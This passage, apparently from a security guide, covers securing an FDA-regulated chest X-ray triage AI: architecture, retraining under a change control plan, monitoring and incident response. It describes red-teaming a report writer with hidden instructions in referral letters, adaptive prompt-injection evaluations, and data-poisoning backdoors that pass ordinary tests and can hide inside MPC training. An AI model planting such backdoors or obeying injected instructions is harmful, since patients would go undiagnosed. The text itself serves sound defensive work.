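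Testers can also underestimate the risk of model theft by allowing the simulated attacker too few queries. A limit of 5,000 is too low, because a hospital gets more than three times as many answers a year through normal use. Failing this test need not stop the product's release, since the loss is mainly commercial, but it should raise the exploitability rating for evasion, as a stolen weight file would.

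A membership-inference audit needs many records from outside the training data. A false-positive rate of 0.1% means ten errors in 10,000 such records but only one in 1,000, so with the smaller set one unusual patient could change the result. These records should also come from the same hospitals and period as the training records. Otherwise, the test may detect another difference between the two groups, such as a scanner upgrade, instead of membership.

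Testing with only a weak attack can make a leaky system look private. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) examines whether tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens for a language model, reveal what text their makers used to build them. One defence removed the most revealing tokens and reduced a simple attack's AUROC to 0.548, close to guessing. An attack that took the defence into account reached 0.694. An audit of the X-ray model should include attacks that account for any privacy protection the manufacturer has added.

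### Red-teaming the report writer

Red-teaming means having people or software play the attacker. To test the report writer, the red team would write referral letters containing hidden instructions and check whether the drafts changed. Garak, a free scanner from NVIDIA, automatically sends a language model many known hostile prompts. It helps find old weaknesses that return after an update, but a model that resists known prompts may still fail against new ones.

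The red team should state what its attacker knows. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) is a good model. Its adaptive attacker knows a defence's prompts and decision rules, has no access to its weights and gets up to ten rounds of queries. That limit would suit a job applicant with few chances to practise, but would be far too low for a hospital user with an account.

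Adaptive tests are expensive, so researchers often run them on fewer cases. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) used 420 cases in its fixed test and 40 in its adaptive one. Defences that did well on the fixed test let up to 50% of adaptive attacks through. But the researchers chose the 40 cases because they were vulnerable, so the comparison probably exaggerates the difference. A manufacturer that runs adaptive tests on fewer cases should choose them at random or report how it chose them.

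A defence can also stop every attack by making the tool useless. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a test protocol that measures how useful the tool remains with the defence in place and how often it asks a person for approval. The frequency of approval requests would matter if the report writer could order scans, because a radiologist who gets 50 requests a day may stop reading them.

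Few ready-made vulnerability tests exist for medical AI. *A Practical Framework for Evaluating Medical AI Security* (2025) proposes a free method for testing medical language models for jailbreaks and privacy leaks across specialties, but reports no results.

### What a pass proves

Suppose the red team tries 300 randomly chosen hostile letters and none succeeds. If *p* is the true success rate, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

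*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The manufacturer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of such letters would succeed, provided the trials are independent. If the team wrote only 30 instructions and pasted each into ten letters, it may have learned little more than it would from 30 trials, for which the upper limit would be about 9.5%.

The bigger problem with random testing is that attackers do not choose inputs at random. Suppose 0.5% of possible wordings would get past the defences. A test of 300 random wordings would miss all of them about 22% of the time. An attacker who could try 1,000 wordings in private would have a 99% chance of finding at least one that works, and could then use it in every letter. Random testing is even worse at finding backdoors, because the test images are unlikely to contain the trigger.

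Passing a test shows that a particular attack, with a stated level of access and effort, failed against one version of the product. A successful attack is stronger evidence because it proves that a weakness exists. FDA's headings for penetration test reports would also suit tests of the model if the manufacturer added the attacker's access, the number of queries, the version tested and how well the attack worked against an undefended model.

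### What manufacturers disclose

Mitra and colleagues searched the summaries of AI devices that FDA publishes for evidence of security assessment. As of April 2025, manufacturers of more than 65% of the devices had either described no assessment method or used one that the researchers judged inadequate. Security risk assessments first appeared in the summaries in 2014 and have appeared more often since.

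The 65% figure measures disclosure more than testing. The summaries contain only information that FDA can release, so a manufacturer may have submitted a full penetration test report that was never made public. It may also prefer not to tell attackers what it tested. The figure combines summaries that report no testing with those that report methods the researchers considered poor, and it includes devices that reached the market before section 524B took effect in 2023.

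Mitra and colleagues also searched FDA's records of recalls and adverse events, along with public databases of software flaws. They found more than 1,460 adverse event reports for AI devices from 2015 to 2024. About 92% concerned malfunctions and 7.8% injuries. Poor image quality was the most common problem, with 421 reports, and another 103 concerned false negatives. Users and manufacturers write these reports, often without knowing the cause, so it is impossible to tell from them how many of the events, if any, were attacks.

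In an earlier search of US government security alerts from 1999 to 2018, the group found 140 records related to medical devices. Attack code was publicly available for 18 of the flaws. Common weaknesses included badly managed passwords and poor access control, which conventional testing is good at finding. The alerts covered medical devices in general, so they provide little information about weaknesses in trained models.

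The group has also built tools that suggest what to test. One searches for published attacks on models like the one in a given device. It found relevant research for four of the five devices the group tried it on. Hallajiyan and colleagues tried SAMD, their newer tool for false-data attacks, on five FDA-cleared devices. Both tools suggest attacks that a tester would still have to try on the actual product.

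## Secure architecture for patient data and model integrity

A penetration tester who breaks into the X-ray service's web portal may also be able to reach the image store, the model or the next update, depending on the service's security architecture. FDA's cybersecurity guidance uses this term for a definition of the whole system, including every connection into or out of it and how the manufacturer secures each one.

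FDA assesses a design against five objectives: authenticity, authorisation, availability, confidentiality, and secure and timely updating and patching. Authenticity means that information or software came from a known source and that nobody has altered it. Authorisation means that people and programs can do only what their roles permit.

FDA sorts the controls that serve these objectives into eight categories. Authentication controls check who or what is connecting, and authorisation controls limit what they may do. The other six are cryptography, integrity, confidentiality, security event logging, recovery from attacks, and software updates. Integrity covers stored code and data, and running programs.

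FDA treats confidentiality more narrowly than a hospital might expect, asking manufacturers to protect data whose disclosure could lead to patient harm, such as cryptographic keys. It generally does not treat the loss of health information as a direct effect on safety, and refers manufacturers to other laws such as HIPAA, the US health privacy law. A manufacturer that designed only for FDA's review could therefore leave stored X-rays poorly protected, even if its keys were secure.

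### Four views of the X-ray service

FDA recommends submitting at least four kinds of architecture view, each with diagrams and explanatory text.

**The global system view** covers every connected part, including those the manufacturer does not own. Suppose each hospital runs a gateway program that sends X-rays to the cloud and puts the returned flags in the radiologists' worklist. The manufacturer would draw five trust boundaries.

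- The *hospital network* contains the scanners, the image archive, the worklist and the gateway.
- The *inference service* receives images, runs the model and returns results.
- The *training environment* holds stored images and labels. Labelling contractors connect to it from outside.
- The *model store* holds approved weights and thresholds.
- The *update channel* carries models to the inference service and gateway software to the hospitals.

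**The multi-patient harm view** describes how the product withstands an attack that could hurt many people at once. FDA's example is a ward of bedside monitors that all restart together. In the X-ray service, one model serves all 40 hospitals, so the manufacturer could release each new version to four of them first. Those four normally get about 22 flags a day, so staff would soon notice a model that flagged nothing. But a trial week would include only about three true cases from the scanner model in the earlier backdoor example, which is too few to reveal that backdoor.

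**The updatability and patchability view** shows an update's full path. A gateway update passes through hospital networks that the manufacturer doesn't control, and FDA wants the design to protect it there too. A retrained model never leaves the cloud, but the view should trace it from the labels, where poisoning enters, rather than from the finished weights.

**Security use case views** cover each function through which an attack could affect safety or effectiveness. For the X-ray service, these would include analysing an image, changing the threshold, retraining and withdrawing a model. Each view should also explain what happens when something goes wrong, such as a connection failing halfway through an image. In its draft guidance on AI devices, FDA asks for at least one use case view that covers the AI, and retraining is the obvious choice.

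### One image, from scanner to worklist

The gateway collects a chest X-ray from the hospital's archive and connects to the inference service. The gateway and the service then prove their identities to each other. This mutual authentication keeps an outside computer from posing as the hospital to submit images, or as the service to collect them. FDA recommends repeating the check for every session and limiting session length.

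Encryption keeps eavesdroppers from reading the image in transit. Each hospital should have its own keys, so that an attacker who breaks into one gateway cannot impersonate the other 39 hospitals. The gateway also signs the image so that tampering can be detected. An ordinary checksum would catch transmission errors, but an attacker who altered the image could recalculate the checksum.

At the edge of the inference service, software checks that each file is well formed and looks like a chest X-ray, and counts queries. The ultrasound attack described earlier needed 500 queries per image. If a hospital had a limit of 100 queries a day and used 50 itself, an intruder on its account would need ten days to complete the attack, and a radiologist would have read the X-ray long before then. But a hospital could have a legitimate reason to exceed its limit, such as a major accident. When the limit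 is exceeded, the service should therefore alert staff and keep analysing new patients' images, but refuse repeated, slightly altered copies of the same image.

The program that runs the model needs to read one image, load the weights and write one result. Under the principle of least privilege, it gets no access to the training archive or to other hospitals' images. An intruder who takes over the program through a malformed file can then reach only what the program can.

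The service signs a result for every image, including those it does not flag. Each result includes the image's identity, the model version, the time and a number the service never reuses. The gateway can therefore reject a result that is forged, old or for another patient. If no valid result arrives within a few minutes, the worklist shows "not analysed", so that no one mistakes a deleted flag for a negative result.

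Finally, the service records the event in a tamper-evident log. Each entry *eᵢ* gets a hash that also depends on the previous entry's hash:

*hᵢ* = H(*hᵢ₋₁*, *eᵢ*)

Changing an old entry in a hash-chained log changes every later hash. An intruder who controls the log server could recalculate those hashes to hide the change, so the service must regularly send the latest hash to a separate system that the intruder cannot reach. The FDA also recommends storing logs away from the device.

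### One model, from training to deployment

The manufacturer keeps training and inference in separate environments with different accounts. A contractor who labels images cannot access the live model, and an intruder in the inference service cannot edit the labels. Poisoned data can still get through, because images have to cross from one environment to the other for each retraining. The defences against this are the second labels and scanner-by-scanner tests described earlier.

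Once a model passes its tests, two employees approve it and a separate signing system signs it. The people who train the model cannot use the signing key on their own. The signature should cover the weights, the threshold and the code that prepares each image, as one package. If it covered only the weights, an attacker could pair a genuine model with a threshold so high that it flagged nothing. The inference service checks the signature whenever it loads the package from the store.

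Rolling back to an earlier version is harder to secure. An old version still has a genuine signature, so an attacker might reinstall one with a known weakness. FDA advises against allowing downgrades unless safety requires them, and suggests signing a new authorisation for each exception. The service would refuse any older model without that authorisation and log any downgrade it accepted.

If a learned model is unsafe, the previous version may be unsafe too. A dishonest contractor who had worked for the manufacturer for two years could have put the same backdoor in last year's model. The older model may also perform badly on images from scanners that hospitals have bought since. The manufacturer should choose a fallback version in advance and retest it on recent images.

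If no version is trustworthy, radiologists should fall back to reading X-rays in their ordinary order. The worklist must show that triage is off, so that they do not take the absence of flags as reassurance. Withdrawing the model also means losing the flags it still produces, which in the earlier backdoor example covered about 36 of the 40 daily cases. Switching it off only for the affected scanner model would keep about 34 of those flags, and staff would know which images to read without its help. That is the better choice if investigators are confident that they have found the only trigger. Otherwise, the manufacturer should withdraw the model entirely.

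The table sorts the main controls by what they do. Some could go in more than one column.

| Boundary | Threat | Prevents it | Detects it | Limits the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital network | An impostor, or altered traffic | Mutual authentication and encryption | Missing or invalid signatures | Separate keys for each hospital |
| Inference service | Repeated queries, or a malicious file | File checks | Alerts on unusual queries | Query limits and least privilege |
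| Training environment | False labels | Restricted accounts | Second labels and tests by scanner | Provenance records, so that staff can remove one contractor's work |
| Model store | Replaced weights | Approval by two people before signing | Signature check at loading | A tested fallback version |
| Update channel | A malicious or outdated update | Signed updates and version numbers | Logs of installed versions | Release to a few hospitals first |

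Most of the preventive controls verify who sent data or whether it changed in transit. They do little against a contractor with a valid account or a clinician who submits an altered image. To counter those attackers, the manufacturer depends on the controls in the last two columns of the table.

### When privacy hides poison

Protecting patients' privacy can remove the information needed to check training labels. If hospitals strip every identifier from their X-rays before sending them for training, the manufacturer can no longer match an X-ray labelled normal with a CT scan from the next day that showed a collapsed lung. It may also fail to notice several copies of one patient's image. As a compromise, each hospital can replace names with codes and keep the key, so that its own staff can look up a suspicious case.

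Secure multi-party computation (MPC), which lets hospitals train a model together without showing one another their data, makes the conflict sharper. In a common form, called secret sharing, each hospital splits every number into random-looking pieces and sends one piece to each of several servers. For example, to contribute the number 7, a hospital might pick 52 and 81 at random, then choose 74 as the third piece so that the total, 207, ends in 07. Another hospital splits 5 into 20, 60 and 25, which total 105. Each server adds the two pieces it holds, giving 72, 141 and 99. These sums total 312, and the last two digits are the right answer, 12. No server receives the 7 or the 5. Training a model this way takes a very large number of such steps.

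MPC guarantees that the servers carry out the agreed calculation on whatever data the hospitals supply, but not that the data are true. *Helen* (2019), which presents a system for this kind of training, notes that even protocols designed for dishonest participants cannot stop one from choosing false inputs. In *SafeNet*, Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea (2022) found that an attacker who controlled one of 20 data owners could plant a backdoor that worked every time. Ordinary accuracy figures did not reveal the backdoor, and the servers could not easily look for the poisoned examples because they held only random-looking pieces of the data.

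Poisoned training data can also weaken the privacy that MPC is supposed to provide. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) altered less than 0.1% of a training set and made targeted inference attacks, such as membership inference, 10 to 100 times more effective against other people's records. MPC keeps the hospitals' data secret during training, but anyone who uses the finished model can still learn about that data from its outputs. A dishonest partner, whose data nobody can inspect, could therefore use poisoned records to learn about another hospital's patients.

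Several defences work without exposing the data. *Helen* suggests checking that inputs fall within set ranges and using cross-validation to identify participants whose data doesn't help the model. A range check would catch an impossible pixel value but not a false label.

Chaudhari and colleagues had each owner train its own model. The servers discarded inaccurate models and took a majority vote of the rest. This still worked well when the attacker controlled up to 9 of the 20 owners. In the X-ray service, though, an average hospital has only about 365 true cases a year to train on. The vote would also fail if one labelling contractor corrupted the data at most of the hospitals.

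In *UTrace*, Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) trace a trained model's mistake to the owners of the data that may have caused it. Their method compares how the mistake would push the model's weights with how each owner's data pushed them during training, then ranks the owners by how responsible they appear. It uses stored training records, so it can work after the owners have deleted their data. They found it effective against ten poisoning attacks, including some spread across several owners. But someone has to notice the mistake first, and by then a patient may already have waited too long for care.

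### The draft's list of controls

FDA's draft guidance on AI devices suggests controls for particular threats, and some of the pairings are odd. It lists differential privacy, MPC and watermarking, along with data authentication and performance monitoring, as controls against attackers who use forged data to cause overfitting or bias.

Differential privacy offers a little protection against forged data because it limits how much any one record can change the model. If training protects each image with ε = 1 and δ near zero, one false label can multiply the chance of a given bad result by at most *e*, or about 2.7. For the 250 false labels in the earlier example, the limit is *e*²⁵⁰, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. The added noise may still weaken an attack in practice. FDA lists differential privacy as a countermeasure to bias, but the noise can worsen bias by making the model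 less accurate for under-represented patients.

MPC does not detect forged data and can hide it, as the experiments above show. The best argument for including MPC is that hospitals that would otherwise refuse to share images might agree to take part, and the more varied training set could reduce accidental overfitting and bias. This would not help against an attacker among the participants.

Watermarking helps prove who owns a model, but it does not keep forged data out of it. A watermark might reveal that someone had replaced the whole model, though a signature does that more reliably.

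These three controls would better suit the draft's "model inversion/stealing" risk, which has no heading of its own in the list of controls. The draft also describes that risk as involving "forged or altered data", so the drafters may have put the controls under the wrong heading.

The draft lists cryptographic hashes and adversarial training as defences against data poisoning, but these pairings also need care. A hash cannot detect that a label was false from the start, and FDA's cybersecurity guidance describes this limit of cryptographic checks. Adversarial training may help with some altered images, but it relies on correct labels.

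The draft offers these controls only as examples to consider, and FDA can still correct the list before it finalizes the guidance. Until then, a manufacturer that copies the pairings into its submission could appear to have addressed forged data without having any control that detects it. The manufacturer should document how each control would affect a specific attack, such as 250 false labels from one contractor.

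### Cloud, hospital server or scanner

The X-ray service runs in the cloud, but the manufacturer could install the model on a server in each hospital or build it into the scanner.

| | Cloud | Hospital server | Scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient images | Leave the hospital | Can stay in the hospital | Can stay in the hospital, and the model reads them before they cross a network |
| Weights | In one place that the manufacturer manages | In 40 places that hospital staff can reach | In every scanner, including those that hospitals resell |
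| Updates | One change reaches everyone | Hospitals may run different versions | Usually depend on the scanner's maker |
| Monitoring | The manufacturer can compare hospitals | Needs hospitals to send logs | Needs scanners to send logs |
| Reach of one failure | All 40 hospitals | One hospital | One scanner, unless a shared update is at fault |

Running the model locally protects patient images but exposes the model's weights. Anyone who extracts the weights from a scanner can prepare adversarial images in private, with no query limit. The manufacturer would also find it harder to notice a backdoor that affected a few cases at each of many hospitals.

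The cloud suits this product because the manufacturer can withdraw a bad model everywhere within minutes, and an outage only means that X-rays are read in their usual order. A device that adjusts a ventilator could not depend on an internet connection in the same way. FDA asks manufacturers to specify how well each part can work on its own when its connection fails, which is a good test of whether a function belongs in the cloud.

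### What confidential computing adds

Conventional encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a program normally has to decrypt the data to use it. Someone who controls the cloud provider's servers could then read patients' X-rays or copy the model's weights. Confidential computing keeps a program's memory encrypted while it runs, inside an area called a trusted execution environment. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes three properties: the provider's software never holds the keys, the hardware detects tampering with memory, and the hardware can sign a statement of which software it started. The last property, called attestation, would let a hospital's gateway check the statement before sending an image.

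A protected environment could also ease the conflict between privacy and integrity. Hospitals could send their images there for duplicate and outlier checks before training, without anyone at the manufacturer or the cloud provider seeing a patient's X-ray. The hospitals' own radiologists would have to recheck the suspicious images.

The protection first covered ordinary processors. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how NVIDIA extended it to the graphics chips (GPUs) that run most large models. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), NVIDIA's H100 does not encrypt its own memory or the direct links between GPUs, but the next generation encrypts both.

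Confidential computing slows models modestly if engineers configure the system well. On the newer chips, Asad and Grunseid, who work for a vendor called Confidential.ai, measured a slowdown of about 1–3% for running language models and 10–13% for training on eight GPUs. Poor configurations caused slowdowns of 30–40%. The X-ray model handles an average of one image every 43 seconds, so the slowdown would hardly affect it. The report-writing model might need some spare capacity, and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measures how much capacity operators should reserve on the older chip.

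Asad and Grunseid did not test whether the protection holds, and other researchers broke it several times in 2026. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (*DDRop*, 2026) defeated Intel's and AMD's versions with a device whose parts cost $159. The attacker must control the server's software and have brief physical access to the machine, as a technician or supplier might. On Intel's system, the attacker could also forge attestation. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), earlier physical attacks on this generation of server memory could only read data, whereas this one can change it. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's system that needs no physical access.

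Another weakness of attestation is that it identifies the software but not the particular server. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research in which a client checked a genuine server but sent its data to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the check to the connection, and none prevented this.

Confidential computing still makes spying much harder for a curious administrator or another cloud customer, so it is worth using for patient images and valuable weights. The manufacturer should not rely on it against the cloud provider itself or anyone with physical access to the servers. It also does not protect a model from its inputs. A protected environment will run a backdoored model exactly as trained, with valid attestation. The model inside will also give an altered X-ray a low score and answer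 queries from someone trying to steal it, because those requests arrive through the same channel as a hospital's.

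## Checkpoints from concept to retirement

A secure architecture cannot stop a manufacturer from signing and releasing a backdoored model, so someone has to decide whether each new model is fit for patients. A checkpoint is a decision that can stop the product. It has a question, the evidence needed to answer it, a criterion for passing, an owner with the authority to refuse, and a list of events that reopen the decision.

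The table gives one possible set for the X-ray service. The criteria are illustrative.

| Checkpoint | Question | Evidence | Passes if | Owner | Reopens if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Can this product be made safe enough to build? | First threat model | Every outcome that could seriously injure a patient has a planned control | Clinical lead | The product gains a new use or power |
| Data acquisition | Can the team trace and trust the data? | Provenance records, second labels | Every image has a known source and two independent labels | Data lead | A supplier changes or suffers a breach |
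| Training | Did the approved data and code produce these weights? | Hashes, access logs | Everything matches the approved list | Engineering lead | Someone finds false labels or unauthorised access |
| Verification | Does the product withstand the attacks in the threat model? | Security tests, results by scanner | Every test meets a criterion set in advance | Tester outside the development team | A new attack appears or a defence changes |
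| Submission | Can a reviewer trace each threat to a control and a test? | Threat model, risk assessment, SBOM, test reports | No threat lacks a documented response | Regulatory lead | The manufacturer plans a change that FDA has not authorised |
| Deployment | Is each hospital running the approved version as intended? | Signature checks, trial at four hospitals | The trial reveals no unexplained change | Operations lead | A hospital adds a scanner model |
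| Monitoring | Does the product still work as well as it did in testing? | Confirmed cases by scanner, vulnerability reports | No scanner has four or more misses in 20 confirmed cases | Patient safety lead | An alarm, complaint or outside report arrives |
| Model update | Is the new model safe to replace the old one? | Retraining tests | Every test passes | Release manager outside the training team | Anyone changes the data, weights or threshold |
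| Retirement | Could anything left behind still hurt someone? | Deletion records, list of keys and copies | The team has accounted for every copy and connection | Security lead | A forgotten copy or connection turns up |

Some early decisions are hard to change later. If the manufacturer does not record who labelled each image as it arrives, it may be unable to find out after an attack. It also has to set aside test images before the labelling contractors see them.

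### Retraining under an authorised plan

The service retrains every year, and a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission to FDA. A manufacturer can describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), included in a submission for the device. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), which followed a December 2024 edition.

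*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the plan's three parts. The description of modifications lists specific changes, such as raising sensitivity by retraining once a year on images from the same scanners. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release the model. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and combined with the others.

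The manufacturer has to follow the plan exactly. According to FDA's 2024 edition, a deviation would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and therefore illegal to sell. If the manufacturer cannot resolve a retrained model's failure to meet its criteria, it should record the failure and not release the model.

One of FDA's hypothetical examples closely resembles the X-ray service. The software reads chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves urgent images up the radiologist's queue. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to improve sensitivity and to add new X-ray machines. The manufacturer then finds that it can train the model to detect collapsed lungs from the same images. The manufacturer needs a new submission to add this function because the plan does not cover it.

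### Does permission to retrain open a new attack path?

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) removes a barrier to data poisoning, though that barrier was already weak. FDA authorises the retraining method before the new training data exist, so an attacker who gets false labels past the manufacturer faces no further review. Requiring a new submission might not expose the attack, because FDA would mainly see test results, and a backdoored model can do well on ordinary tests.

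Some details of a plan could help an attacker. FDA's 2024 edition recommends that public documents summarise the planned changes, test methods and performance requirements, apart from trade secrets. From these summaries, an attacker could learn which tests a poisoned model has to pass. Some plans also start retraining when the manufacturer detects drift, so someone who can shift the input data could influence when retraining happens. FDA will also consider plans in which software installs updates automatically, which may leave nobody able to stop a bad one. The X-ray manufacturer can avoid the last two problems by retraining on a fixed date and having a person approve each release.

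Acceptance criteria that tolerate a small loss of performance need particular care. FDA's example of a patient monitor allows the retrained model to be slightly less sensitive than the original, within a margin set in advance. Suppose the X-ray service's plan allowed a loss of five percentage points. The scanner backdoor described earlier lowers overall sensitivity from 95% to 90.5%, so the model could pass if the test set were large enough. It would fail a separate test for the affected scanner, where its sensitivity is only 50%. Small losses could also add up if the manufacturer compared each model only with the previous one, so FDA recommends comparing each model with the original as well.

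A PCCP can also strengthen security because an authorised plan is binding, while most of FDA's security advice is optional. A manufacturer that includes a test for each scanner in its plan can't drop that test when a release is running late. The 2024 edition's sample questions include how the manufacturer prevents malicious additions to or deletions from its data, and how it validates the cybersecurity of updates.

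Changing the plan generally requires a new submission, but attackers' methods change all the time. The manufacturer can put tests that should stay relevant in the plan and newer ones in its own release procedure, where they can only block a release. FDA does not treat skipping an authorised change as a deviation.

For the X-ray service, five checks could control each retraining.

1. **Check the data.** Before training, count images and true cases by hospital, scanner and labeller, and look for duplicates. Stop if a rate has changed and nobody can explain why.
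2. **Test each scanner.** Use new images that the manufacturer's own radiologists have labelled, with at least 20 true cases per scanner model. Stop if the model misses four or more of 20.
3. **Compare the old and new models.** Run both on the same images, and have a radiologist read those that only the old model flagged. Stop if true cases among them cluster by scanner or hospital.
4. **Repeat the attack tests.** Rerun the backdoor scan, the evasion test and the membership-inference audit, because new weights may do worse on any of them. Stop if a result misses its criterion.
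5. **Rehearse the release.** Check the signature and practise returning to the fallback version. Stop if staff can't do it.

A model with 50% sensitivity on a scanner would fail the second check 99.9% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a model working normally. None of the five checks would reliably detect a backdoor triggered by an artificial mark.

### Monitoring with few confirmed cases

Section 524B requires a plan for vulnerabilities found after release. Under FDA's draft guidance on AI devices, however, a performance monitoring plan is usually optional for a 510(k) product unless the rules for that device type require one. This leaves a gap, because a backdoor would probably first appear as missed cases and would not be in any public list of software flaws. The X-ray manufacturer should write a performance monitoring plan even if FDA doesn't ask for one.

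Suppose the backdoored AI has been released. Scanners of the affected model image about 40 true cases in ten days, and the AI misses about 20 of them instead of 2. If hospitals confirm every case, anyone who charts misses by scanner will see the change.

If hospitals confirm only 5% of cases, the manufacturer can check only about two of the 40. There is a 25% chance that the AI flagged both, which would make the scanner look perfect. One miss would also be weak evidence, because the AI would miss at least one of two cases from a healthy scanner about 10% of the time. If there were ten equally common scanner models, all healthy, investigating every miss would lead to at least one false alarm in 64% of ten-day periods.

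Waiting for 20 confirmed cases and investigating if there are four or more misses is far more reliable, but it takes time.

| Share of true cases confirmed | Days to collect 20 from the affected scanner | Extra misses by then |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 9 |
| One in six | 30 | 54 |
| 5% | 100 | 180 |

The monthly check proposed earlier for this backdoor would therefore need hospitals to confirm at least one in six of the scanner's cases.

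Choosing which cases to confirm can solve much of this problem. Radiologists read every X-ray anyway, and an average hospital sees one collapsed lung a day. If every hospital returned all of its radiologists' positive reports, the manufacturer would receive about 40 a day. Checking a random 5% of all images would mean checking 100 a day, of which only about two would show a collapsed lung. Confirming only the images the AI flagged would be worse, because the manufacturer would never see the cases it missed.

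Radiologists' reports are an imperfect standard because a radiologist who relies on the service may overlook a faint case that it didn't flag, and that miss won't be counted. In its 2024 edition, FDA asks manufacturers to consider whether errors in the reference diagnosis are correlated with the model's errors.

The manufacturer can also track the number of flags without waiting for diagnoses. At the false-flag rate assumed earlier, the affected scanner normally produces about 218 flags in ten days. If the backdoor hid only true cases, the total would drop to about 200, which could be ordinary variation. If it also suppressed half the false flags, the total would be about 110, a noticeable drop. A sudden fall is therefore worth investigating, but a steady count does little to rule out a backdoor.

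### Drift, data fault or attack?

A drop in sensitivity on one scanner looks the same whether an attack or an accident caused it. FDA's draft lists possible causes of such a drop, including changes in patients, input data and users' behaviour, and corruption in the data pipeline, such as missing values and duplicate records.

The manufacturer can narrow down the cause by running this year's and last year's models on two sets of images from the affected scanner, one recent and one from before the drop. Neither model should have trained on these images, and radiologists should have confirmed the diagnoses.

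| Result | Likely location of the fault | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Both models do well on older images and badly on recent ones | The images | Scanner software updates, and whether files match the scanner's originals |
| Only the new model does badly, on both sets | The new weights | Training labels and who supplied them |
| Both models do badly on both sets | Both models, or the reference diagnoses | The originally authorised model and a fresh reading of the images |
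| Both models do well on both sets | The live service | The installed version, the threshold and whether someone altered results |

If the received files differ from the scanner's originals, something damaged or altered them on the way. If they match, the change happened at the scanner or in the patients. An attacker could be responsible in either case, since they could have altered the files in transit or changed the scanner's settings. Bad weights can also result from honest labelling mistakes. Provenance records may identify the account that supplied the false labels, but showing intent takes an investigation. The manufacturer should protect patients before it settles whether the act was deliberate.

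### When an outsider finds the weakness

A security researcher may find a weakness before the monitoring team does. FDA says the required procedures for coordinated disclosure could cover weaknesses reported by researchers and suppliers, those the manufacturer finds itself, and how it informs users. At a minimum, the X-ray manufacturer needs a public contact address, someone to answer the messages sent there, and a way to reproduce the reported weakness on the version in use.

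Deciding what to publish about a flaw is harder for a model than for a code library. A notice about a library can give the faulty version and its replacement. If a mark on an image makes a model miss collapsed lungs, describing the mark would let anyone use it until the manufacturer has retrained and tested a new model. The manufacturer could warn hospitals immediately, screen for the mark, and agree with the researcher who found the flaw to publish the details once the new model is in use.

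### Incident response when the fault is in the weights

Staff can often recover from an ordinary malware infection by wiping the computer and reinstalling clean software, but if the signed model contains a backdoor, reinstalling it brings the backdoor back. The X-ray manufacturer could respond in this order.

1. **Contain it.** Turn off triage for the affected scanner or for the whole service, as described earlier.
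2. **Preserve the evidence.** Copy the weights, training data, labels and logs before anyone corrects them.
3. **Find the patients.** In 100 days, the affected scanner would produce about 400 true cases, and the service would miss about 200. Hospitals can search radiologists' reports for collapsed lungs that the service did not flag, then check whether a delay hurt anyone. Rerunning the stored images on a clean model may find cases that the radiologists overlooked too.
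4. **Remove the cause.** Discard the suspect labels, relabel the images, retrain and repeat every check.
5. **Restore the service in stages.** Start with a few hospitals and confirm all their positive cases.

The fourth step could take the manufacturer outside its PCCP. In one of FDA's 2024 examples, a maker of ventilator software needs a new submission because it has to use a different reference standard from the one in its plan. The X-ray manufacturer could face the same problem if it replaced its labelling contractors with hospital radiologists. To avoid a delay during an incident, it should include a second labelling method in the original plan, along with criteria for returning to an earlier model.

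The law on urgent fixes is also hard to apply to models. FDA interprets the updates and patches that section 524B requires as changes to device code, and weights are not code in the everyday sense. A manufacturer would still be unwise to treat a dangerous model as exempt, because the weights determine what the device does.

### Who has to be told

US manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to FDA, usually within 30 calendar days of learning about them. When they start a correction or removal to reduce a risk to health, they must report it within ten working days. Hospitals have ten working days to report a death or serious injury that a device may have caused. In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation generally gives manufacturers 15 days to report a serious incident, and less for a death or a serious public health threat.

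The X-ray service misses two cases a day when it works normally, so a single miss may not indicate a malfunction, but twenty from one scanner in ten days could. The manufacturer should choose in advance who decides when a pattern has become reportable. In its 2024 edition, FDA also asks how manufacturers will track misdiagnoses that do not meet the criteria for an adverse event.

FDA's 2016 postmarket guidance gives manufacturers an incentive to fix vulnerabilities quickly. The agency does not intend to enforce the requirement to report a correction if the vulnerability has caused no known deaths or serious harm and the manufacturer tells customers within 30 days, distributes a fix within 60 days and belongs to an information-sharing organisation. Sixty days may be too short to relabel, retrain and validate an X-ray model, which is another reason to keep a tested fallback.

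### FDA's three patching metrics

FDA recommends that manufacturers track at least three measures, or equivalents, and include them in premarket submissions when available:

- the percentage of identified vulnerabilities that the manufacturer has updated or patched
- the time from identifying a vulnerability to updating or patching it
- the time from the release of an update to its complete installation on devices in use, as far as the manufacturer knows

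Suppose the X-ray manufacturer identifies 20 vulnerabilities in a year and patches 18, taking 30 days on average. Its first two measures are 90% and 30 days. One patch is for the gateway program in the hospitals. Thirty-eight hospitals install it within a week, but the last takes 200 days, which is the third measure for that patch. For a model in the cloud, the third measure would be close to zero.

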